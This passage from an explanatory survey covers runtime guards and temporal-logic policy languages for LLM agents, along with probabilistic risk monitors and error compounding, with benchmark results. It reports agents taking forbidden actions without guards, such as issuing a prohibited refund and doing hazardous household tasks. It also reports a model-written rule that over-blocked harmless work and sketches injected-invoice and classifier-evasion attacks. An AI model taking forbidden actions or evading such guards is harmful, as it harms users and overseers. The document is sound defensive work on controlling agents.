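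The strongest argument for using one language throughout is that guarantees often fail at the boundaries between parts. A label is useless if the code that retries a failed task discards it. Zhou and colleagues therefore insist that the scaffolding and its retry logic belong in the same language as the model's code. But switching is a lot of work for developers whose existing agents are in Python. It also creates some difficulty for the models, which have seen a great deal of Python and no LLMbda. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.2 needed three attempts to write a short factorial function in the new language. The low rate of type errors in Elba suggests that models had less trouble with Haskell.

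However, no agent can run entirely on code written in one language. The payment assistant needs a library to read PDF invoices, another to handle the network connection, and an operating system. A bug in the PDF library could let an attacker take over the whole program, including its labels. Until recently, proofs took so much work that it was impractical to do much about this.

### The falling cost of proof

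The work required for such proofs fell sharply in 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of verification used to take experts years. The proofs are about the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

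Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, far more than anyone could read, but nobody needs to. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is an especially good job for language models because a small, verified program checks the result. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

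EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 test programs that call the libraries, with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Under those conditions, the programs exit normally without crashes, memory errors or failed internal checks. Library code that the test programs never reach may still contain bugs.

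Easier proofs could reduce what users of agents have to trust. A developer could verify the PDF library, or ask a model to prove that Elba's Haskell functions do what their types specify. The library proofs started from a requirement that suits almost any software, that the program doesn't crash. Such projects will often need more specific requirements. A rule about who may receive a company's money has to come from the company, and proving that a million lines of code follow the wrong rule would not make the payments any safer.

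## The case for checking each action against temporal rules

Developers who already have a working agent may not want to rewrite it in Haskell or LLMbda. They can instead let the agent plan freely and use a specification language only to write rules about its actions, which a guard enforces. They can then add a rule without changing the agent, and keep the same rules when they switch to a better model.

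*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, makes this argument for an AWS product. A language model can affect the outside world only through the program that runs its tools, so the controls belong there. Hard-coding the whole workflow would remove much of the uncertainty, but also most of the reason for using a model. Asking a person to approve every step leads to approval fatigue. Rules written in the prompt can be overridden by an attacker. AWS therefore wants a "safety envelope" of permitted actions within which the agent can act freely.

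The payment guard described earlier enforced one rule, which its designer could prove by hand. A company needs dozens of rules, written by people who may not be logicians, so the notation matters. The languages below differ mainly in how well they can refer to the agent's past actions.

### Rules with a trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language in which every rule has the same three parts. Suppose a user regularly asks an assistant to send money to Bob, their son. The transfers are harmless until the assistant finds a different Bob. This rule makes it ask first:

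```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event, here a transfer that is about to happen. It can also be a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of a task. The check lists conditions that must all hold for the rule to apply, and `!` means "not". Each condition is a function in ordinary code, so somebody has to write one that identifies family members. The last part is the response, where AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a fixed action, or ask the model to reconsider.

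Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. The first wrote and ran Python code in response to 750 risky requests in 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories, which accounted for 58 programs, the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the request asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the remaining programs. The researchers then acted as the user and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless.

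The second agent controlled a robot doing household tasks. Without rules, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category, and with rules it completed none in any of the ten categories. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things that may get wet, covered 96 hazardous cases. With the rules, the agent's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

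The third was a self-driving system, tested in eight scenarios where it had previously broken traffic rules or failed to finish its journey. The rules mostly changed driving settings, such as the distance to the car in front, and the car passed every run.

Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average for the code and household agents, whose runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds. If the response is to ask the user, the agent waits until the user answers.

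The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. The results are therefore evidence that AgentSpec can express rules against known hazards, but weak evidence about hazards nobody has listed. OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules, after seeing a tenth of the code and household cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases. It saw no driving examples, and its driving rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. One of its household rules banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

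### One policy in three forms

Many companies have a policy like "authenticate before reading an account". As a rule about a single call, it might look like this in AgentSpec:

```
rule @authenticate_first
trigger read_account
check !is_authenticated
enforce stop
end
```

The rule is short because the logic for checking authentication is inside the function `is_authenticated`. If the user logged in before the conversation began, the function can check a signed login token. If the agent authenticates the user during the conversation, the function has to search the agent's history. AgentSpec permits this, but the required order of events is then written in Python code, where it is hard to analyse.

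A temporal formula states the order directly:

$$G(read \rightarrow O\,auth)$$

This has the same form as the earlier rule about payments and approvals. Here $auth$ is true at the steps where an authentication succeeds, and $read$ is true where the agent reads the account. Some languages have no operator for the past and express the rule with $U$, "until":

$$(\neg read\ U\ auth) \lor G\,\neg read$$

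Either the agent doesn't read the account until an authentication has succeeded, or it never reads the account. The second option is needed because $U$ requires the authentication to happen eventually, and an agent that neither authenticates nor reads the account hasn't broken the policy.

Software can translate either formula into a state machine:

| Current state | An authentication succeeds | The agent tries to read the account | Anything else |
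|---|---|---|---|
| Not authenticated | Move to "authenticated" | Violation | Stay |
| Authenticated | Stay | Allow it and stay | Stay |

Here is the machine on two traces:

| Step | Passing trace | State afterwards | Failing trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Look up the opening hours | Not authenticated | Look up the opening hours | Not authenticated |
| 1 | Authenticate; the result is a user number | Authenticated | Authenticate; the result is "user not found" | Not authenticated |
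| 2 | Read the account | Authenticated | Read the account | Violation |

The agent makes the same three kinds of call in both traces. Only the result at step 1 differs, so a guard that checks only the last call can't tell the traces apart. With the state machine, the guard can refuse the read and stay in "not authenticated", so the agent can try to authenticate again.

All three versions have the same gap. A customer who authenticates as themselves can then ask for someone else's account. To close it, the formula has to refer to the person as well as the event:

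$$\forall x\ G(read(x) \rightarrow O\,auth(x))$$

This means that for every customer $x$, the agent reads $x$'s account only after authenticating $x$. The guard now needs more than two states, because it has to record which customers the agent has authenticated.

### Checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a system whose rules can refer to earlier calls, their results and the current state of the company's database. Rewritten in simpler notation, its version of the policy for a shop's customer-service agent is:

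```
before get_order_details(order)
  require an earlier lookup = find_user_id_by_email(...)
  where lookup.succeeded
    and lookup.result == owner(order)
```

Before the agent gets an order's details, it must have successfully looked up a customer by email, and that customer must own the order. Here `lookup.result` is the user number that the lookup returned, and `owner` reads from the database.

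Rules can also concern later calls, such as "after opening a file, close it". An unfinished trace isn't enough to determine whether the agent will follow such a rule, so before each call Agent-C checks whether the trace, with the new call added, could still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. It converts the rules and the trace into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a *solver* (a program that searches for values that make a set of conditions true). If no such values exist, Agent-C forbids the call. An agent that tries to finish with a file still open gets an error instead of a normal ending, but Agent-C can't make it close the file, because guards usually can't force an agent to act.

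With an open model, Agent-C can see the probabilities of the next fragments of text and intervene as the model writes. After the model writes a function name and its arguments, the solver checks the call. If the solver rejects it, Agent-C goes back to where the function name began and has the model write a different one. In the shop example, the model first writes `get_order_details`, and after the rejection it writes `find_user_id_by_email`. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose all these probabilities, so with those models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. The open model Qwen3-8B completed 42% of the shop tasks when Agent-C went back and 37% when it prompted again.

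Kamath and colleagues proved that a trace that satisfies the rules will still satisfy them after any call that Agent-C releases. They then tested the system on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Agent-C, the agent followed every rule in every run.

| Tasks | Model | Conformance without a guard | Utility without a guard | Utility with AgentSpec | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
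| Shop | Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
| Shop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | Not tested | 80.5% |
| Shop | GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | Not tested | 73.6% |
| Airline | Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | Not tested | 43.5% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | Not tested | 42.8% |

The gains in utility come partly from how it is measured. An unguarded agent gets no credit for a task it completes after making even one forbidden call, so preventing that call can only help the run's score. Even so, the gains for the stronger models are small. On the airline tasks, Agent-C raised Claude's conformance by 30 percentage points but its utility by only 1.5, which is about the margin of error. Apparently, most of the runs that would have broken a rule still failed the task with the guard in place.

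Qwen3-32B gained much more. It also did slightly better with AgentSpec than with Agent-C on the airline tasks, although AgentSpec let through violations in about a fifth of the runs. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model to judge each call, did worse than both. Qwen3-32B's utility on the shop tasks fell to 9.6% with DynaGuard, and some violations still got through.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. Without a guard, Claude took the harmful action in 29% of runs. In one task, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal, and the agent tried to issue it even though its instructions prohibited this. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

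The policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. But the printed rule accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so an agent could follow the rule perfectly and still violate the policy. Something else has to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

The checks take time. With Qwen3-32B, an average task took 480 seconds with Agent-C, 409 with AgentSpec and 333 without a guard.

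### One formula to score, block and train

A team could easily end up with different versions of a policy in its tests, guard and training data. AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same temporal formulas for all three.

For scoring, each rule has a weight, and a finished trace gets a score between 0 and 1:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all the rules}}$$

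Suppose a procedure has three rules: authenticate before reading the account, read it exactly once, and use the right account number. In Elkoussy and Perez's scheme, rules of these kinds have weights of 3, 3 and 1. An agent that reads the account before authenticating but follows the other two rules scores $1 - 3/7$, or about 0.57.

To decide whether to block a proposed call, AgentLTL adds it to the trace and checks whether this would break a rule beyond repair. If a rule requires another step before the account is read, reading the account first would break it permanently. The rule "Every search must eventually be followed by a citation" can't be broken this way, because a citation could still come later, so AgentLTL checks it only when the run is over.

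"Before" means different things in Agent-C and AgentLTL. In Agent-C, the rule is satisfied if the agent never gets any order details. AgentLTL's `Before` is false unless both calls occur, so an agent that authenticates the customer and then has no reason to read the account loses points. `Before` also compares only the first use of each tool, so it wouldn't catch an agent that authenticates one customer and later reads two customers' accounts. A developer who moved a rule from one language to the other could change the policy without noticing.

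Elkoussy and Perez tested blocking on seven models with twelve kinds of procedure. The tools did simple arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, so the models couldn't guess the procedure from the names. The gentler setting blocked a forbidden call with a warning, but let it through if the model immediately repeated it exactly. This setting raised the average score of five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered the scores of the two models that had done best without it. The stricter setting ended a run after repeated violations of the same rule, and three models scored lower with it than with no guard.

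The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task many times and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The AgentLTL score made up half of the reward, and a correct answer and similarity to a reference solution each made up a quarter. Training raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 0.56 to 0.78 on the full benchmark, and its share of correct answers from 13% to 57%. It also reduced the model's tool calls per task from 50 to 9. On two procedures left out of training, correct answers rose from 8% to 46%.

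Because half of the reward came from other sources, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the formulas. An average score of 0.78 means the trained model still broke rules. Training could reduce the number of calls a guard has to refuse, but it doesn't guarantee compliance with the rules as the guard does.

### Contracts that also cover the surroundings

An agent can break a rule because another part of the system failed. Suppose a company's login service reports a successful authentication but leaves out the user number. If the agent then reads the wrong account, an operator needs to know whether to repair the agent or the service.

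*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) addresses this with an idea from the design of physical machinery. Each contract in its system, ContrAgent, has two temporal formulas. The *assumption* states what the agent's surroundings must provide, and the *guarantee* states what the agent must do if they provide it. For the account policy, the assumption could be that every successful authentication comes with a user number, and the guarantee could be that the agent reads accounts only after a successful authentication. ContrAgent checks the two formulas separately and reports which failed.

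Contracts can also include counts and amounts, such as "at most two transfers" or "no refund above $42". After each event, ContrAgent stores only what remains for the agent to satisfy, so the work per step doesn't grow with the length of the trace. When it refuses a call, it names the contract involved and, where possible, gives the agent a next step, such as checking the refund policy first. If the agent is about to finish without sending a required confirmation, ContrAgent reminds it to send one, and the contract fails if the agent still doesn't.

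Before the agent runs, ContrAgent checks whether all the contracts can be satisfied at once. It would find a conflict between a contract that requires more than seven uses of a tool and another that allows at most five. But it tests only whether some trace satisfies every contract, and a trace with no actions satisfies many contracts. For example, one contract might forbid reading an account before authenticating, and another might forbid authenticating before reading the account, perhaps because the security question is stored there. An agent that does neither satisfies both contracts, so the check would find no conflict, even though the agent could never help a customer.

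Xiao and colleagues tested enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. The company's procedures permit some of the tasks and forbid others. The agent used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 91% | 32% | None |
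| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

This is the best evidence in this group for letting an agent plan freely under temporal rules. Under ContrAgent, the agent completed almost as many permitted tasks as it did with no policy, whereas the other two methods made it refuse many legitimate requests. The gap was widest for procedures with ten or more constraints, where an agent with the policy in its prompt completed 18% of the permitted tasks and one under ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks (68%).

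The contracts did less well on recorded runs from 23 models, where they caught 75% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Giving ContrAgent perfect information about whether the agent's main action had succeeded would have raised this only to 75.4%. ContrAgent's verdicts are exact only for rules that someone has written, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that the contracts left out part of the policy.

### How far the resemblance to Lustre goes

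The guard in each of these systems takes in one event at a time and produces a verdict, much like a Lustre program:

$$(v_n, s_{n+1}) = f(e_n, s_n)$$

Here $e_n$ is the event at step $n$, $v_n$ is the verdict, and $s_n$ is the guard's stored state. The earlier two-line Lustre monitor for approval is the same state machine as the one for authentication.

But these languages guarantee less about the guard itself than Scade does. Scade's compiler makes sure a program has one result at each step and runs in bounded memory. AgentSpec's conditions are arbitrary Python functions, so one could consult a web page that changes between runs. Agent-C's solver gets a longer formula after each call, and Kamath and colleagues gave it a time limit of two minutes, which would be far too long for a flight computer. ContrAgent is the closest to Lustre, because it tests each event with a fixed set of deterministic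 conditions and then updates its state.

The four languages treat a run as a single ordered list of events, and none has an account of concurrency like Lingua Franca's. Suppose the scaffolding sends the authentication and the request to read the account at the same time. The guard's verdict on the read may depend on whether the authentication result has come back yet, which depends on the network. The guard always gives the same verdict for the same list, but the list can differ between runs. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the database. If two agents shared it, an order's owner could change between the check and the call. Lingua Franca could remove the first problem by giving the events a fixed order in logical time before they reach the guard.

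Elapsed time is also missing from temporal rules unless somebody adds it. In ContrAgent's formulas, "next" means the agent's next action, whether that comes after a millisecond or a week, so a rule that an authentication expires after ten minutes needs a clock. ContrAgent has a condition for the time since an event, but Xiao and colleagues leave it out of their formal model. The simplest remedy is to treat time as an input, as the driving coach did with the time of each reply. If the trace includes the clock reading at each step, the guard will give the same result on replay.

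### Policy languages in commercial use

Amazon already sells a guard of this kind. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a trial version in December 2025, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) followed in March. AgentCore is a service for running agents. Its gateway sits between an agent and its tools, and checks each request against rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. One of AWS's examples allows refunds below $500:

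```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ProcessRefund",
  resource
) when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };
```

The gateway blocks anything that no rule permits. A `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule, so the order of the rules doesn't matter, as with equations in Lustre.

AWS claims that Cedar gives the same decision for identical requests, regardless of the state of the system. This is true only if the current time counts as part of the request. One of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, so the same refund could be allowed one day and refused the next.

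Cedar has no loops and doesn't remember earlier requests, which makes its rules easy to analyse. AWS's software turns them into mathematical formulas and can prove, for example, that a rule permits nothing because it requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once. It can also determine whether an edit would allow more requests. Companies can write policies in English for a language model to translate into Cedar, and AWS uses these proofs to find mistakes in the translation. The proofs would reveal a contradiction, but not that someone had written $5,000 where the company meant $500.

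Cedar has no memory of earlier calls, so it can express "authenticate before reading an account" only in the first of the three forms above, by checking something like a login token. In August 2026, AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* acknowledged that rules about single calls miss some kinds of harm. For example, an agent might look up one account and then transfer money to another, or place a series of orders that are each below the approval limit but together exceed the budget. AWS therefore added temporal policies, written in a new open-source language called Dogwood, which includes all of Cedar and can also express required earlier steps, running totals and time windows.

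Academic work on temporal rules also has commercial ties. Xiao and Liu developed ContrAgent from open-source software published by Sponsio Labs, the company where they work.

AWS promises "deterministic enforcement with strong guarantees", and adds in its August announcement that an agent can't reason its way around rules it doesn't see. The announcement describes the design to support this, but reports no tests of how many attacks the rules stop or how many tasks agents still complete. The design does support the narrower claim that the gateway applies the written rules to every request it receives. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), these requests can include tool calls, messages to other agents and calls to the model itself. Developers still have to make sure every action goes through the gateway, because it can't check actions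 that bypass it.

The rules also have to be the right ones. To stop transfers to the wrong account, AWS suggests requiring that a value in one call match the result of an earlier call. In the electrician's invoice example, the attacker's account number also matches the result of an earlier call, because the agent found it by searching the user's email. The rule would stop the attack only if it required the number to come from the address book.

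## The case for probabilistic guarantees

A guard can check definitively whether an account number matches one in the user's address book, but not whether an invoice is genuine or a document is confidential. Software that judges such things usually produces a probability, and the agent's next step is also partly random. Some researchers therefore think a specification should limit the probability of harm.

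*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines contracts with probabilistic guarantees. Hard rules, such as a spending limit, must hold throughout a session with at least a stated probability. An agent may break soft rules, perhaps about tone, but must recover within a set number of steps with at least the same probability.

Forcing an uncertain judgement into a yes or no also loses information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives the example of a guard that keeps company secrets from leaving in an outgoing request. The request draws on two messages, and a classifier gives one a 45% chance of containing secrets and the other 25%. A guard that ignores anything below 50% treats both as harmless. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one message contains a secret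 is $1 - 0.55 \times 0.75$, or about 59%.

### Predicting trouble from past runs

Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A guard that waits until the robot is about to break this rule may act too late, because the robot could be upstairs by then. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the risk earlier. The system, previously called Pro2Guard, comes from the group that developed AgentSpec.

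ProbGuard learns a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others. An expert chooses yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot is in the kitchen, and each possible combination of answers is a state. The software then counts the moves between states in recorded runs. Here are made-up counts for a robot whose stove stays on:

| Current state | Next: in the kitchen | Next: away | Next: away too long |
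|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | 180 (90%) | 20 (10%) | 0 |
| Away | 30 (60%) | 15 (30%) | 5 (10%) |
| Away too long | 0 | 0 | Always |

Let $k_h$ be the probability that a robot now in the kitchen reaches the unsafe state within $h$ steps, and let $a_h$ be the same for a robot that is away. Both are zero for $h = 0$, and each further step follows from the one before:

$$k_h = 0.9\,k_{h-1} + 0.1\,a_{h-1} \qquad a_h = 0.6\,k_{h-1} + 0.3\,a_{h-1} + 0.1$$

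| Steps ahead | Risk from the kitchen | Risk when away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 14.5% |

If the designer wants at least a 90% chance of staying safe for three steps, the monitor leaves the robot alone in the kitchen and intervenes when it walks out. Walking out breaks no rule, but it reduces the chance of staying safe to 85.5%.

From the kitchen, the risk is about 72% within 100 steps, and it approaches 100% as the run gets longer, because this chain has no state in which the robot finishes cooking. ProbGuard can also add one to the count of every move that the expert considers possible, since a move that never occurred in the recorded runs may still be possible. In the table, this would raise the chance of going from "away" to "away too long" from 10% to 11.3% (6 in 53).

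When the probability of staying safe falls below the threshold, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the predicted risk, but the model can ignore it.

### Household robots and cars

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
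|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warn the model | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the agent | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and preserved 80.4% of the agent's unmonitored completion rate. The agent still completed fewer than half of all tasks, and at least 38% of its runs were safe but incomplete.

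The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system with no language model. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave up to 15.84 seconds of warning. But in three scenarios, the warning came less than a second before the violation. Stricter thresholds gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but a threshold of 50% flagged 75% of the safe drives, and 70% flagged all of them.

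Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also proved how many recorded runs the chain needs for its estimates to be within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. For the household tasks, that number ranges from 530 to about 100,000. The experiments used 30 runs per task, so the estimated probabilities don't have this guarantee, though the results are evidence that the warnings are useful. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agent safety and concluded that the guarantees of monitors like this one cover only single steps or short horizons.

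### When the future differs from the past

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested this assumption on 357 runs of an agent doing office and technical tasks. Each state records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. A statistical test rejected the assumption. Using the previous state as well as the current one improved predictions of the next state from 75.3% to 81.6%, but it didn't help the paper's monitor catch more violations.

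The type of task made a much bigger difference. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a mild level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In technical tasks, the chance was below 5% from any state. A chain learned from both types of task together would be wrong for each, and an agent's mix of tasks can change from week to week.

With a separate chain for each type of task, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations and flagged 4 of 34 safe runs. However, the labels were based mostly on which tools and files the agent used, so they couldn't distinguish an email full of customer data from a properly anonymised one. All 100 communication runs counted as violations, so the monitor may partly have been predicting the labelling rules.

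A new model can make ProbGuard's chain obsolete. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that defence organisations buy models as components, which the vendor updates on its own schedule. ProbGuard doesn't update its chain while the agent is in use, so someone has to record new runs after each change. The proof for the payment guard doesn't need updating when the model changes.

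Attackers are a harder problem because they choose the agent's inputs. A redaction tool that misses 10% of names in ordinary documents might miss every name that an attacker has spelled to evade it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their risk estimates assume attackers can't change how often tools fail, which is a strong assumption for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

### Probability inside a synchronous language

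Lustre cannot express that a sensor reading is probably wrong. *Reactive Probabilistic Programming* (Baudart, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) adds this ability to Zelus, a language similar to Lustre. The resulting language, ProbZelus, combines deterministic control and explicit uncertainty in one program with one semantics.

The following program, simplified from Baudart, Mandel and Tasson (2023), in *Density-Based Semantics for Reactive Probabilistic Programming*, tracks a boat by radar:

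```
proba tracker(reading) = x where
  rec init x = start
  and x = sample(gaussian(f(last x), sx))
  and () = observe(gaussian(g(x), sy), reading)

node main(reading) = msg where
  rec x_dist = infer(tracker(reading))
  and msg = controller(x_dist)
```

The first part is a probabilistic model. The function `f` predicts the boat's position from its previous position, and `sample` draws a position near that prediction. The function `g` calculates what the radar should show for that position, and `observe` gives more weight to positions that fit the actual reading. In the second part, `infer` turns this model into a probability distribution over positions, and an ordinary deterministic controller uses that distribution to send the boat a message.

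The type system separates deterministic code from probabilistic code. Deterministic code can't call `sample` and can use a probabilistic model only through `infer`. The controller therefore always sends the same message for the same sequence of distributions. Later readings may change the estimate of where the boat was a minute ago, but the program can't take back a message it has already sent.

The 2023 semantics treats chance as one more input:

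$$(x_n, w_n, s_{n+1}) = f(i_n, r_n, s_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $x_n$ is the resulting position, and $w_n$ measures how well that position fits the reading. For a given $r_n$, the program produces exactly one result. Treating a language model's replies as inputs to the scaffolding uses the same idea, but ProbZelus also specifies how likely each input is.

To describe a language model in this way, ProbZelus would first need the probabilities of the model's possible replies. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) presents a Python library that makes an open model's next-fragment probabilities available to `sample` and `observe`. Closed models are a problem here, as they were for Agent-C.

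Memory and computing time are further obstacles. Each position of the boat depends only on the previous one, whereas a language model's reply depends on the whole conversation. ProbZelus can calculate the distribution exactly for some models built from bell curves. Otherwise it approximates the distribution by running many copies of the model, which for an agent could mean hundreds of language model calls at every step. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the growing conversation by showing the language model only the current state. Software can then run the language model on each state it can reach and compute the exact probability of a bad outcome, but few useful agents can work without memory.

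Even a perfect distribution over replies would not give the probability of harm. For the payment assistant, somebody would also have to model the inbox, the bank and the thief, whereas the boat's `f` and `g` come from physics and geometry.

### How errors add up

A small error rate per step can make failure likely over a long run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a simple baseline. If every step must be right, and each step is right 99% of the time independently of the others, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. Real agents can do better by correcting their mistakes, or worse if one mistake leads to another.

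*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their earlier errors are still in the conversation. Showing them only the most recent turns reduced this effect in a task where older turns didn't matter. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason before answering.

Data on whole tasks can't settle how the failure rate changes during a run. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need, but later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. If half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and agents have a 20% chance of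 failing in each hour of a hard task but never fail at an easy one, the overall failure rate is 10% in the first hour, 8.9% in the second and 7.8% in the third, because easy tasks make up a growing share of the runs that haven't failed.

### Combining proofs and estimates

Most agents need both fixed rules and judgements. Suppose a proved guard limits the payment assistant to £500 a day, and a classifier decides whether each invoice is genuine. If harm requires either an overspend or a misjudged invoice, then:

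$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{an assumption of the proof fails}) + P(\text{the classifier errs})$$

The proved rule adds no risk as long as its assumptions hold, for example that every payment passes through the guard. The inequality is true even if the two kinds of failure tend to happen together.

The classifier's risk grows with use. If it errs independently once in 1,000 invoices, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 invoices is about 63%, as with the fraud filter discussed earlier. Correlation can change this figure completely, even though the average stays at one error per 1,000 invoices:

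| How the errors occur | Chance of at least one in 1,000 invoices | Average number of errors when there are any |
|---|---|---|
| All together or not at all | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| In independent batches of 100 | 1.0% | About 100 |
| Independently | 63% | 1.6 |
| Never more than one per 1,000 | 100% | 1 |

When errors are correlated, days with errors can be rarer but much worse. For example, a thief who finds one wording that fools the classifier can use it on every invoice.

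A backup also helps less when its errors are correlated with those of the original. Two independent classifiers with this error rate would both miss the same forgery once in a million times. But in an experiment with 18,000 tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when at least one of two copies of the same model failed, both failed 90% of the time. With that much overlap, two classifiers would both err about 950 times in a million, so the second would add almost nothing. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different company made no significant further difference.

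When correlations are unknown, Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate the worst-case risk. In their example, an agent redacts the secrets in one file, combines it with another, and emails the result. The first file is sensitive with probability 90%, redaction fails with probability 10%, and the second file is sensitive with probability 20%. If these events are independent, the risk of a leak is $0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2$, or 27.2%. In the worst case, redaction fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second is not, so the risk is $0.1 + 0.2$, or 30%. A guard that blocks emails with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one only if it used the worst case. The exact calculation becomes too slow for long runs, so they use a faster method that can overestimate the risk but never underestimates it.

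### Ruling out catastrophes

Supporters of deterministic guards reply that catastrophic actions should be impossible, however low their estimated probability. A company can budget for an occasional mistaken payment of £240, but not in the same way for an agent deleting the only copy of its patients' records. At a risk of one in 100,000 per run, about ten such deletions would be expected in a million runs.

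Rare events are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million runs, a tester needs about three million independent runs without a failure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had too little data to measure performance confidently even at a 95% success rate. An attacker can also make an otherwise rare action common.

This reply is persuasive for any action that a program can recognise and that the agent doesn't need to take. A guard can refuse every command to delete patient records, but it can't refuse all harmful medical advice unless something judges which advice is harmful. Where such judgements are unavoidable, a fixed rule can still limit the damage. Under the £500 daily limit, forged invoices can't cost the user more than £500 a day, even if the classifier misjudges every one.

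## Whether fixed control flow helps or hinders the work

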